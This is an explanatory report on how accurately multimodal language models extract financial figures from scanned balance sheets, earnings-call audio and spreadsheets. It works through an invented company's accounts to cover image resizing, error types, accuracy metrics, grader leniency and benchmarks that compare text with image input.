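# How reliably multimodal language models extract financial data from scans, recordings and tables

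## How scans, recordings and tables reach one model

Financial data extraction turns the figures in company reports, filings, spreadsheets and recorded calls into records that a database or a valuation can use. For a long time, people did this by retyping the figures. A multimodal model, which is a language model that accepts images or audio as well as text, can take a scanned balance sheet, a recording and a table in one prompt and return the requested figures directly. Some of those figures are wrong but look the same as correct ones, so anyone who uses such a model has to decide which figures a person must check.

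How reliably a model extracts financial data depends partly on what happens to the source before the model produces any output. Tarnbrook, an invented manufacturer, reports its results for the third quarter of 2026 in three forms. Its balance sheet, which exists only as a scan, is in thousands of dollars and shows assets of 9,412,700, liabilities of 6,118,200 and equity of 3,294,500. A spreadsheet gives revenue of 1,284.6 million dollars and a net loss of (48.3) million, where the brackets mark a negative number. On the earnings call, where executives discuss results with analysts, the finance chief puts revenue at "about one point two eight billion" and cites an adjusted profit of 51 million.

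### Tokens, encoders and context

A model processes its input in units called tokens, which can be pieces of text, patches of an image or short slices of audio. Google estimates that a text token is about four characters long and that 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words.

Images and sound pass through an encoder before they reach the language network. An encoder is a network that turns image patches or slices of audio into lists of numbers the language network can use. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) describes the usual design, in which each kind of input has its own encoder and one shared language network handles everything. A model that takes text, images and audio this way is called omni-modal. Cho and Park report that these models often answer differently when the same content arrives as sound and as a picture.

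The context is everything the model receives at once, up to a maximum size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum context of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which input can fill 922,000. Google's *Gemini models* lists a limit of 1,048,576 input tokens for Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic offers a million tokens on some Claude models and 200,000 or more on the others.

### Two routes for a page

A scanner records a page as a grid of pixels, with no characters in it. If the page is converted first, a separate program turns the image into text using optical character recognition (OCR), and the model receives only that text. In direct reading, the model receives the page image itself.

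A PDF exported from a word processor or an accounting system stores machine-readable characters, called its text layer, along with the layout. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the system converts every page to an image and supplies the extracted text with it. OpenAI also sends text and page images together, and Google does the same from Gemini 3 onwards, according to its *Document understanding*, with no charge for the embedded text.

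A bare scan has no text layer. The specifications in Google's *Document understanding* for cloud customers say "OCR for scanned PDFs: Not used by default". If Tarnbrook had exported its balance sheet, the model would receive the characters 3,294,500 and a picture of them. From the scan, it receives only the picture. Google therefore advises customers to use PDFs with real text where they can. Some office scanners run OCR themselves and store the result as a text layer behind the picture, so any OCR mistakes presumably reach the model too.

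### An 8-point digit before and after resizing

An A4 page scanned at 200 dots per inch is 1,654 by 2,339 pixels. A point is 1/72 inch, so 8-point type, a common size for the small print in accounts, measures 8/72 × 200 = 22.2 pixels. A digit is roughly 70 per cent of the type size, or about 15.6 pixels tall, which is easy enough to read.

The model may receive a smaller image than the original. Anthropic's *Vision* explains that Claude processes an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, one token each, so an image takes ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. Tarnbrook's page would need 60 × 84 = 5,040 tokens. Older Claude models, on what Anthropic calls the standard tier, allow at most 1,568 tokens per image and 1,568 pixels on the long side. Under the rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the system shrinks the page to the largest size that keeps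 its proportions and meets both limits. This reduces the page to 924 by 1,307 pixels, or 33 × 47 = 1,551 tokens, and the digit to about 8.7 pixels.

At that height, 3 and 8 start to look alike. They differ mainly on the left, where the 3 has two openings and the 8 has closed curves. In a plain typeface, each opening is about three or four pixels high in the original scan and about two after resizing. Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, so the black strokes and white gaps both become greyer. A speck of dirt or faint print can then make the two digits indistinguishable. The encoder compresses the image further, fitting the whole figure 3,294,500, now about 54 pixels wide, into two or three patches.

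A finer scan does not help on this tier. Anthropic's example, an A4 page at 130 dots per inch, is reduced to the same 924 by 1,307 pixels, and a page scanned at 300 would be too. A higher limit does help. Claude 4.7 and later models allow 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels, which leaves the digit almost unchanged.

OpenAI uses patches of 32 pixels and lets the developer choose a level of detail. GPT-6 Astra keeps a page of this size whole by default, while its "high" setting, despite the name, caps the image at 2,500 patches. Older models such as GPT-4o work with 512-pixel tiles and first shrink the page until its short side measures 768 pixels. Applied to Tarnbrook's page, the published rules give these results:

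| Model and setting | Page after resizing (pixels) | Image tokens | Height of an 8-point digit (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 1,654 × 2,339 | – | 15.6 |
| Claude, standard tier | 924 × 1,307 | 1,551 | 8.7 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,624 × 2,296 | 4,756 | 15.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 1,654 × 2,339 | 4,618 | 15.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 1,335 × 1,888 | 2,974 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o, "high" or default | 768 × 1,086 | 1,105 | 7.2 |

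Google's documentation gives image detail in tokens, so the same calculation is not possible for Gemini. Pages keep their size up to 3,072 by 3,072 pixels, but Google's *Media resolution* lists a default of 560 tokens for a PDF page and 1,120 for a page sent as an image. The high setting raises the PDF page to 1,120. Token counts are hard to compare across companies because one company's token may carry more detail than another's. Google reports that quality usually levels off at 560 tokens and that the high setting rarely improves OCR on standard documents. It does not define "standard", so this finding may not apply to a faxed page of 8-point notes.

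Resizing therefore depends largely on which model and setting the user picks. It also happens without notice unless someone prevents it. Anthropic lets developers mark an image to be rejected instead of resized if it is too large, but this option does not cover PDF pages, which the server converts to images at dimensions the user does not control.

Another remedy is to split the page and send each part separately. On the standard tier, half of Tarnbrook's page sent alone arrives with digits about 12 pixels tall. But the words "in thousands" are at the top of the balance sheet, so the lower half, which contains the equity line, would arrive without them. The model could then read 3,294,500 as about three million dollars instead of about three billion. Anthropic cautions against cropping out context just to enlarge the text.

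More detailed images also use more context. Just under 200 full-size scanned pages fill the input of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic accepts up to 600 PDF pages in a request to a model with a million tokens of context, and each page typically uses 1,500 to 3,000 text tokens in addition to its image tokens. If every image uses the maximum of 4,784 tokens, the context is full after roughly 130 to 160 pages. Gemini accepts up to 1,000 pages, which use 560,000 image tokens at the default setting and fit within its context.

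### Why an unreadable digit comes back as a plausible one

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one. Google's cloud guide describes the usual controls. "Top-K" limits the choice to the K most probable tokens, and "temperature" sets how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the rule always picks the most probable token.

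An idealised formula shows what this means for a blurred digit:

P(digit | image, text) ∝ P(image | digit) × P(digit | text)

The first factor on the right is the evidence from the pixels. The second is how likely each digit is given the surrounding text, including neighbouring figures, last year's column and the usual pattern of such statements. Suppose the first digit of Tarnbrook's equity is sharp, and a 3 is 100 times more likely than an 8 to produce those pixels. If the text favours neither digit, the 3 gets a probability of 99 per cent. Now suppose a fold in the paper runs through the digit and the pixels fit both equally well. The first factor then cancels out, and the result depends only on the text. If the text favours the 8 by three to two, the 8 gets 60 per cent, and at temperature 0 the model returns 8,294,500 nearly every time. A real network does not do this calculation explicitly,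 but it can use the same two kinds of evidence.

The output looks the same whether the model gave a digit a probability of 99 or 60 per cent. Running the request again does not help much, because at temperature 0 the model tends to return the same guess. A model can answer "unreadable" only when that is the more likely text, though training or an explicit instruction can make it so. Classical OCR also confuses 3 and 8, but it uses less of the surrounding text, so its errors are more likely to look like errors.

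A model can sometimes infer a digit it cannot read. If the 8 in Tarnbrook's liabilities is illegible, a capable model could still supply it by subtracting equity from assets, which gives 6,118,200. The inferred figure would hide any mistake in the printed statement.

Anthropic warns that Claude may hallucinate (state things the input does not contain) when images are low-quality, rotated or under 200 pixels. Google gives a similar warning about handwriting, and OpenAI recommends enlarging small text.

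### Speech

Recordings can also reach the model through conversion or direct reading. In conversion, a speech recognition program turns the recording into a transcript, which the model receives as ordinary text. In direct reading, an audio encoder turns short slices of sound into audio tokens. *FINAUDIO* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of audio models on financial recordings, describes the encoder as aligning the sound with the language model's input space.

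Few of the leading models accept audio directly. Google's Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 families do. OpenAI lists audio as "Not supported" for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's input guides for Claude cover images and PDFs but no audio formats, so Tarnbrook's call has to be transcribed before either model can use it.

Google's pages give different limits for audio in a Gemini prompt. One allows up to 9.5 hours, while *Audio understanding (speech only)*, written for cloud customers, allows about 8.4 hours or a million tokens. The audio guide lists a rate of 32 tokens a second, and the newer table for Gemini 3 and 4 lists 25. At 25, an hour-long call uses 90,000 tokens, while a transcript of it, at 150 spoken words a minute, would use some 11,000 to 15,000. The extra tokens keep things a transcript drops, such as tone and hesitation, but some information is still lost because Google compresses the sound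 and merges all channels into one. When two people recorded on separate tracks talk at once, their voices overlap in the merged audio.

Many audio models accept far less at a time. Cao and colleagues tested seven, cutting long calls into 30-second segments to suit them and joining the resulting text. An hour makes 120 segments, and a cut can fall anywhere. One that fell inside the finance chief's sentence might leave "one point two" at the end of one segment and "eight billion" at the start of the next, where it could pass for a complete figure. The team also noticed that the models sometimes misinterpreted numbers and financial terms. "Fifteen" and "fifty" are easy to confuse in speech, as 3 and 8 are in print, because they differ only in stress and a final n. A poor phone line can blur both differences, and the model then chooses the more likely number, as it does with a blurred digit.

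### Spreadsheets and flattened tables

A spreadsheet looks like the safest input, since its figures are already characters. The risk lies in the layout. A language model takes in a sequence, so software has to write the grid out as a line of text. Part of Tarnbrook's income statement, separated by commas, might come out like this:

```
,Three months to 30 September,,Nine months to 30 September,
$ million,2026,2025,2026,2025
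Revenue,1284.6,1301.2,3902.5,3866.0
Restructuring charge,-71.4,,-88.0,
Net profit (loss),-48.3,12.6,-31.0,40.2
```

On screen, "Three months to 30 September" spans two columns, but in the file it belongs to the first and the second has an empty heading. The model has to count commas back through three lines to identify what 12.6 refers to. The restructuring row is riskier because some programs drop empty cells and separate the rest with spaces, which leaves "Restructuring charge -71.4 -88.0". The nine-month charge for 2026 is then second in its row, where every other row has the figure for the three months of 2025, so the model can copy the number correctly but assign it to the wrong period. Text taken from a PDF can fail in the same way, but the page image still shows the columns.

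Number formats can also cause errors. A cell that displays (48.3) may store −48.3, or it may store −48,300,000 with a format that shows millions. The model receives either the displayed text or the stored value, depending on which the software exports. If it receives −48,300,000, a heading of "$ million" is wrong.

The providers treat these files differently. Google extracts every file type other than PDF as pure text, which loses charts and formatting. OpenAI has a separate process for spreadsheets. *Responses API now has expanded file input types*, a post on the company's developer forum, explains that the system parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, so it would miss a total in row 1,400 of a ledger. It also adds a model-written summary and information about the headers. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the model always handles spreadsheets by writing a short program that opens the file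 and looks up the cell. This keeps the grid intact, though the program still has to pick the right row and column.

ChatGPT Enterprise processes embedded images only in PDFs. If Tarnbrook's balance sheet were pasted into a Word report as a picture, the model would not receive it. OpenAI advises converting such files to PDF first.

### What a correct record contains

The item to extract is a field, and the number is only part of it. A complete field has a value, a unit, a sign, a period and a source. For Tarnbrook the correct records are these:

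| Field | Value | Unit | Sign | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 9,412,700 | thousand dollars | + | at 30 September 2026 | scan, page 4 |
| Total liabilities | 6,118,200 | thousand dollars | + | at 30 September 2026 | scan, page 4 |
| Equity | 3,294,500 | thousand dollars | + | at 30 September 2026 | scan, page 4 |
| Revenue | 1,284.6 | million dollars | + | three months to 30 September 2026 | spreadsheet, cell B3 |
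| Net profit (loss) | 48.3 | million dollars | − | three months to 30 September 2026 | spreadsheet, cell B5 |
| Revenue, as spoken | about 1.28 | billion dollars | + | three months to 30 September 2026 | call, at 7 min 12 s |
| Adjusted profit | 51 | million dollars | + | three months to 30 September 2026 | call, at 8 min 40 s |

The balance sheet describes a single day and the income statement covers three months, so "third quarter" would be too imprecise for the first three rows. The two revenue figures agree, because 1,284.6 million rounds to 1.28 billion. The spoken figure should keep its "about", because a model that returned 1,280.0 million from the call would be adding precision the finance chief never gave.

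Tarnbrook's adjusted profit and net loss differ by 99.3 million, and both figures are correct. Companies calculate adjusted profit by leaving out costs that management considers exceptional, such as Tarnbrook's restructuring charge. A model that recorded the 51 million adjusted profit as net profit would report a gain instead of a loss, even if it read every digit correctly.

The source column lets a reviewer find the figure. For a scan, it can hold coordinates as well as a page number. Claude returns coordinates in pixels of the resized image, so those from the standard tier must be multiplied by 1.79 to match Tarnbrook's original page. Anthropic describes such positions as approximate, and Google says its own models are not precise at locating text in PDFs.

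Operating cash flow appears in none of Tarnbrook's three sources. If someone requests it, the correct record has an empty value and the note "not stated".

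## What counts as an error, and how error rates add up

An extracted figure can have the wrong unit, sign or period even when every digit is right. The table lists eight kinds of error, each with a result a model could return for Tarnbrook.

| Error | Field requested | Correct record | Model's result | To a reader without the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit | Total liabilities | 6,118,200 thousand | 6,113,200 thousand | Plausible |
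| Scale error | Equity | 3,294,500 thousand | 3,294,500 single dollars | Obvious |
| Wrong sign | Net profit (loss) | −48.3 million | 48.3 million | Plausible |
| Period error | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 1,284.6 million | 1,301.2 million, from 2025 | Plausible |
| Wrong row or column | Net profit (loss) | −48.3 million | −71.4 million, the restructuring charge | Plausible |
| Wrong definition | Net profit (loss) | −48.3 million | 51 million, the adjusted profit | Plausible |
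| Omission | Restructuring charge | −71.4 million | Empty | Obvious in a short list |
| Fabricated value | Operating cash flow | Not stated | 62.0 million | Plausible |

Most of these results look plausible because they are real figures from the same documents, or very close to them. Revenue for the third quarter of 2025, for example, is only 1.3 per cent above the correct figure. A scale error in a large item is easier to catch, since equity of 3.3 million dollars makes no sense for a company with quarterly revenue of 1.28 billion, but the same error in a small legal provision could go unnoticed. When the list of fields is fixed, an omission leaves an empty cell, but when a row is missing from a schedule of 300 loans, there is no empty cell to show it.

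Some errors depend on conventions that the source may not explain. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested AI agents on a database from the researchers' employer, the financial data company Daloopa. The database labels the year from April 2022 to March 2023 as 2022, while the agents assumed it was 2023. Of the best system's 46 errors, 29 concerned the period, nine came from choosing a similar but wrong item, and only one was a sign error. The agents queried a database instead of reading pages, so the proportions may be quite different for scans.

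Differences in how a measure is defined cause similar problems. Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval* includes a question about the adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation) of YDUQS, a Brazilian education company. The correct answer was 1.4587 billion reais, but one chatbot found only an unadjusted figure of 1.33 billion, which is 9 per cent lower. Either figure looks plausible on its own.

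### Field accuracy, precision and recall

Suppose a user requests 40 fields and the documents state 38 of them. The model returns 37 values, of which 35 are correct, one is wrong and one is fabricated. It misses two fields that the documents do state, and correctly leaves one unstated field empty. The usual measures give four different scores for this output:

| Measure | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
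| Field accuracy | correct fields, including correct blanks / fields requested | 36/40 = 90.0% |
| Precision | correct values / values returned | 35/37 = 94.6% |
| Recall | correct values / values stated in the source | 35/38 = 92.1% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 93.3% |

Fabricated values lower precision, omissions lower recall, and wrong values lower both. F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two.

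Benchmarks differ in what they leave out of their accuracy scores. Mantle's *Assets & Wealth Extraction Benchmark* reports fabricated values separately and does not count them against accuracy, so this output would score 92.1 per cent. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) leaves out fields that the model declines to answer, which would give 94.6 per cent. Under that rule, a model that answered only its ten easiest fields could score 100 per cent. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) credits correct blanks and penalises both omissions and fabrications, which would give 90 per cent.

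### From fields to documents

Someone who loads a whole record into a valuation needs every field to be right. If each of a document's n fields is correct with probability p and errors are independent, the share of documents with no error is pⁿ. At 99 per cent field accuracy and 40 fields, 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.67, so about a third of the documents contain at least one error.

| Field accuracy | Documents with no error (40 fields each) | Wrong fields in 10,000 documents |
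|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 20,000 |
| 99% | 67% | 4,000 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 400 |

The last column is 400,000 fields multiplied by the error rate, whether or not the errors are independent. The share of clean documents does depend on independence, which is unlikely in practice. A model that misses the words "in thousands" gets every amount on Tarnbrook's balance sheet wrong, and a bad scan can spoil a dozen digits at once. With 4,000 errors, 99 per cent of the documents would be clean if the errors completely filled 100 documents, but only 60 per cent would be if each error fell in a different document.

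*RealDocBench* (Joshi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy both by field and by question, with about 2.8 fields per question. When Claude Opus 4.8 converted the pages to text, 93.0 per cent of fields were correct, and 87.1 per cent of questions had every field correct. If errors were independent, that second figure would be about 82 per cent. The errors were therefore probably concentrated in fewer questions, although differences in the number of fields per question could explain part of the gap.

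Errors add up in the same way in recordings. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 speech recognition systems on dictated workplace messages containing amounts, dates, reference numbers and other exact values. Across all the systems, accuracy per value stayed between 82 and 85 per cent however many values a recording contained. But the share of recordings with no errors fell from 63.5 per cent for those with three values to 41.4 per cent for those with seven or eight.

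A measure's name can be misleading. *Designing Production-Scale OCR for India* (2026) calculates "document-level" exact match as the average over the fields in a document, so a document with 39 of 40 fields right scores 97.5 per cent even though it contains an error.

### Word error rate and spoken figures

Researchers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which compares the output with a correct reference transcript:

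WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words in the reference transcript. Transcribing "fifteen" as "fifty" therefore counts the same as transcribing "the" as "a". An hour-long call at 150 words a minute has about 9,000 words. If the system gets one word wrong in each of 90 figures, the word error rate rises by 90/9,000, or one percentage point. If the speakers mention 300 figures, 30 per cent of them are wrong.

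Formatting alone can change a measured error rate by several points. *Earnings25* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the speech recognition model Whisper large-v2 on 498 hours of earnings calls. Its word error rate was 14.0 per cent on the raw text. The same output had an error rate of 8.0 per cent after the team removed capitals and punctuation and standardised written forms in both the model's transcripts and the reference transcripts.

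A low word error rate is also a poor guide to which system to choose. The system with the lowest rate in the test by Baumgartner and colleagues, 4.3 per cent, ranked twelfth of the 19 at recovering exact values. The rank correlation between word error rate and recovery was −0.28, where −1 would mean the two rankings agreed completely. The size of this mismatch is uncertain, because the correlation was −0.73 in an earlier version of the study, which tested 12 systems and scored words differently. Numbers and measurements were the easiest values to recover. Just over half of the failures involved web, email and postal addresses, commands and file paths, which executives rarely read out on earnings calls.

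A better measure counts only the figures. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) applies the formula above only to sums of money. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses an entity error rate, which counts a name or term as correct only if every word in it is right. That rule suits "one point two eight billion", where one wrong word out of five makes the whole figure wrong.

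### Tolerance and model graders

Many tests accept an answer within a set percentage of the reference. This tolerance is reasonable for the finance chief's "about one point two eight billion", which is 0.4 per cent below the exact revenue. But it also hides real errors. Tarnbrook's nine-month revenue was 3,902.5 million dollars in 2026 and 3,866.0 million in 2025, a difference of 0.9 per cent, so a test with a 1 per cent tolerance marks the wrong year's figure as correct. The liabilities figure with an 8 misread as a 3 also passes, because it is off by less than 0.1 per cent.

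Partial credit has a similar effect. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) describes a score that checks each answer at tolerances t of 0, 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 per cent, with weights of 1/(1 + 20t). If a model returns Tarnbrook's third-quarter revenue for 2025 instead of 2026, the answer fails the two strictest checks but passes the other three, earning 45 per cent of the mark.

In the Daloopa test, Claude Opus 4.1 with ordinary web search scored 31.4 per cent on exact matches and 67.5 per cent within 1 per cent of the reference. The company attributes many of the misses to rounding and formatting. That may be right, but the tolerance score alone can't confirm it, because a figure within 1 per cent of the reference could also be the one for a neighbouring year. Joshi and colleagues avoid the problem by removing currency signs and thousands separators, then requiring the numbers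 to be equal.

Instead of applying fixed rules, an evaluation can use a grader, a second language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference. Graders can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format, which a strict rule may reject. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, took 12 models' answers to 406 questions on Indian financial regulation and scored them in several ways. Strict matching gave scores from 75.1 to 89.7 per cent, and a model grader gave 87.2 to 94.8 per cent. When an answer counted as correct if either method accepted it, scores ranged from 94.1 to 98.0 per cent, and the model that had come last under strict matching tied for first.

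Some of that increase was undeserved. Pall checked 28 verdicts from an earlier grader by hand, and every mistaken verdict gave credit for a wrong final answer that followed sound working. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as graders, 60 to 65 per cent of the mistakes by the three best were wrong answers marked as correct. Graders do much better on plain integers. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agreed with fixed rules on 99.31 per cent of 70,431 answers to mathematics exam questions, although GPT-5 was more lenient than the rules in 351 of the 483 disagreements.

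Researchers also tend to check graders for only one kind of mistake. Kim and Huang reviewed all 524 answers that their grader had marked wrong in the main configurations and overturned 13. They did not estimate how many wrong answers it had marked right, so their corrections could only raise the scores.

A grader's mistakes can make a very accurate system look better or worse than it is. If 1 per cent of the values are wrong and the grader accepts a tenth of those, the measured error rate is 0.9 per cent. If the grader also rejects one correct value in 200, the measured rate rises to 1.4 per cent. When a figure's unit, sign and period are known, a short program can do the comparison instead of a model.

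### Extraction, question answering and calculation

Many financial benchmarks ask questions that require a model to find a document, read several figures and calculate with them, so a wrong answer does not show which step failed. For example, Tarnbrook's quarterly result worsened from 2025 by 12.6 − (−48.3) = 60.9 million dollars. A model could read both figures correctly and still answer 35.7 million by ignoring the minus sign in the subtraction. A model can also misread figures and still answer correctly. Tarnbrook's liabilities are 65 per cent of its assets whether the model reads both figures as thousands or as single dollars.

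*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the software company Databricks, combines all these steps. Its 133 questions draw on 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. The newest agents tested averaged 34.1 per cent, but this does not mean that they misread two thirds of the figures.

Error analyses can separate the steps, but they differ on which one fails most often. In *FinDeepIndicator* (2026), where agents construct financial indicators, 87.7 per cent of 300 failures began with the data, such as a wrong entry or a missing field, and 2.6 per cent with the calculation. The annotators recorded only the first error in each case, so these figures exclude any later arithmetic errors. *FinMMDocR* (2025), which tests multimodal models on financial documents, attributes 5 of 100 errors to arithmetic and the largest group to misunderstanding the document.

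Results on FinQA, an older set of questions about company reports, differ on what share of errors comes from extraction. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) attributes 9 of 100 errors to finding the facts, 7 to faulty questions or reference answers, and the rest to logic. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) reports that having the model write code for its calculations helped cut arithmetic errors from 208 to 25. Extraction errors and questions spanning several tables then made up 58.5 per cent of the remaining errors. The split therefore depends heavily on the system and on how the annotators define each category.

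An official error label can misstate the cause of an error. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, examined a competition in which each entry had to return both the value a company filing reports and the value its accounting relationships imply. If the reported value was right and the implied value wrong, the organisers recorded a calculation error. But one of the three rules behind the questions concerns items that should not be negative, and in all 110 of its published practice cases the calculation was only a change of sign. If the test cases work the same way, at least 11 of one joint winner's 12 calculation errors were on cases that required only a sign change. In those cases, either the grader accepted a wrong reported value or the system added figures when it should have reversed a sign.

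The choice of grader also affected how errors were classified. For one simple baseline on 680 cases, a program counted 74 extraction errors and 390 calculation errors, while a model grader counted 27 and 427. The organisers attribute the difference to number formats. Beskorovainyi recommends a separate calculation score, based only on cases where the reported value matches the reference.

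## Experiments that vary the format of the same figures

A model can get a benchmark question wrong because the question is hard or because the format is hard to read or hear. To tell the two apart, researchers give a model the same content in different formats, as typed text, an image or sound, and compare the answers. A model whose answers change with the format shows cross-modal inconsistency. For Tarnbrook, that could mean a model extracts revenue of 1,284.6 million correctly from the spreadsheet but misreads it on a printout of the same sheet.

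### The same questions as text and as images

Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, built the benchmark REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests). Each model receives every question in three formats: all text, all image, and one part text and the other an image. The questions come from three existing sets (exam questions, school science and arithmetic word problems) and a new set of simultaneous equations that no model can have seen in training. The images show black type on white at 200 dots per inch, and no question is longer than 800 characters.

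The team also had each model transcribe the image in a separate request. A question counted in the main results only if the model got every letter and digit right, so any remaining differences probably come from something other than misreading. The check ignored punctuation, so a model that transcribed (48.3) as 48.3 would pass, an error that matters more in accounts than in exam questions. The team reports that including mathematical symbols in the check made almost no difference to its own results.

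Two formulas summarise the answers, the render-equivalence rate (RER) and the cross-modality failure rate (CFR):

RER = questions with the same answer in all three formats / all questions

CFR = questions right in at least one format but not in all three / questions right in at least one format

Suppose a user asks a model to extract ten of Tarnbrook's figures from each of the three formats. The model gets six right in every format and gives the same wrong value each time for a seventh. It gets two more right only from text, and gives three different wrong values for the last. The RER is 7/10, or 70 per cent, because the repeated mistake counts as consistent. The CFR is 2/8, or 25 per cent.

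Across 15 models, the RER ran from 6.6 to 90.7 per cent. The lowest score, from DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, has little to do with format, because that model got only 25 to 30 per cent of the exam questions right in any format, and guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. GPT-5-mini, which had the highest score, still failed in at least one format on 8.7 per cent of the questions it could answer in another.

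| Model | RER | CFR | Word problems right, from text | Word problems right, from image | RER with varied images (REST+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 8.7% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% | 95.6% | 94.1% | 65.7% |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% | 19.6% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 40.3% | 79.4% | 50.5% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6% | 98.0% | 15.5% | 0.7% | 5.8% |

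Most models did better from text than from images, though InternVL3-14B is an exception in the table.

The last column comes from REST+, a harder version that shows each of 1,085 exam questions as ten images. Nine combine three fonts with three resolutions, and the tenth uses coloured type. The best RER was 72.1 per cent. Some of the drop from 90.7 probably comes from the test's design, because more answers have to match and the mix of questions differs.

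Resolution mattered most for some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3 per cent of the images correctly at 200 dots per inch but only 57.4 per cent at 50, although a person could still read the images at that resolution. GPT-5-mini fell from 97.1 to 89.6 per cent. Including the misread questions changed no model's RER by more than 1.6 points in the original REST, but in REST+ it cut Claude Haiku's from 65.7 to 45.8 per cent. Most of the inconsistency on clean pages therefore arises after the model has read the characters, while misreading accounts for a large part of it on poor scans.

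### What happens after the model has read the page

Some of the gap seems to come from models working through problems less fully when the question arrives as an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on text and images. On arithmetic word problems, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6 per cent from text and 30.7 per cent from images. Its average response shrank from 617 characters to 32 because it skipped the intermediate steps. After the team trained it to respond to the images with its own worked answers, its image score rose to 92.7 per cent. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the comparison, scored 95.8 per cent from text and 96.5 per cent from images.

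This fault should affect requests for a margin or a growth rate more than requests for a printed figure, because copying a figure takes no working. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Van Sprang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in every format and still found inconsistent answers. *TokenSwap* (2026), a test that replaces words in a prompt with pictures, found that longer inputs don't explain the gap either. Blank images of the same size changed the accuracy of nine models by no more than one point, whereas the gap generally grew as pictures replaced more of the words.

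The two main studies disagree about fonts. Van Sprang and colleagues found that most models' accuracy varied by less than two points between typefaces, while Sun and colleagues measured swings of up to 38 points, with a handwriting font lowering accuracy most. Sun's team suggests that the earlier study measured consistency while their own measured accuracy, but the earlier study also reports accuracy by font. The different fonts and the request for step-by-step reasoning are more likely reasons. Printed accounts rarely use handwriting fonts, so the smaller effect is probably the better guide for most documents.

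Most of these images are also artificial, with a typed question drawn on a white background. When Sun's team used real pages from scientific papers, all five models they tested did better from images than from text, with GPT-5.2 rising from 51.9 per cent on text to 77.3 per cent on images. The team attributes this to the many real PDF pages that models see in training. On Wikipedia pages, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse from screenshots (94.0 per cent) than from text (97.5 per cent). These results are encouraging for ordinary prose, but the team had removed from the scientific set any questions that depended on tables and figures, which are the parts of a company report that an analyst needs most.

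### Finance tasks from text and from page images

A test by Mercor, which sells expert-made data to AI developers, comes closer to an analyst's work. *AI can't read an investor deck* (Chauhan, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 tasks based on earnings reports, investor presentations and fee schedules. Each task requires a model to find numbers and calculate a result such as a margin or a growth rate. The models received either an image of the page or text in which the team had written out its information.

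| Model | Right from text | Right from page image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 of 25 (80%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 4 tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 of 25 (76%) | 14 of 25 (56%) | 5 tasks |
| GPT-5.4 | 18 of 25 (72%) | 14 of 25 (56%) | 4 tasks |

Without any source, no model got more than one task right, so the models were not recalling the answers from training. But the differences between formats are small, and each of the 25 tasks is worth four percentage points. If a model's results differed on four tasks and all four favored the same format, a split that uneven would still occur by chance one time in eight. With five tasks, it would occur one time in 16. All three models did worse from images, which makes a real gap more likely, but they were given the same tasks and may have failed on the same few pages.

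The two versions also differ in more than format, because whoever wrote the text had already found the relevant numbers and read them off the charts. In one task, the models had to give the dollar difference between two trend lines at one point on a price chart. From the text, all three answered 4.00 dollars. From the image, Gemini got it right, Claude picked the wrong point and answered 2.00, and GPT-5.4 answered 4.30, just outside the permitted tolerance. GPT-5.4's error was in estimating a position on a chart, so it may have little bearing on how well models read a balance sheet with printed digits. The team names misreading as the main cause of failure from images, with models often taking a plausible value from the wrong part of a crowded page.

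Each model failed five to seven tasks even when given the figures as text. In some of these, the model had the right inputs but used the wrong operation, such as returning an absolute difference when the task called for a percentage change. A score based only on images would not have separated these errors from errors in reading the image.

Mercor has a commercial interest in finding gaps that expert-made data could fill, and it shares its full methodology only on request. All three developers have released newer models since the test in May 2026. The result is a reason to test page images separately, but the test is too small and too old to give an error rate for today's models.

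### Adding sound

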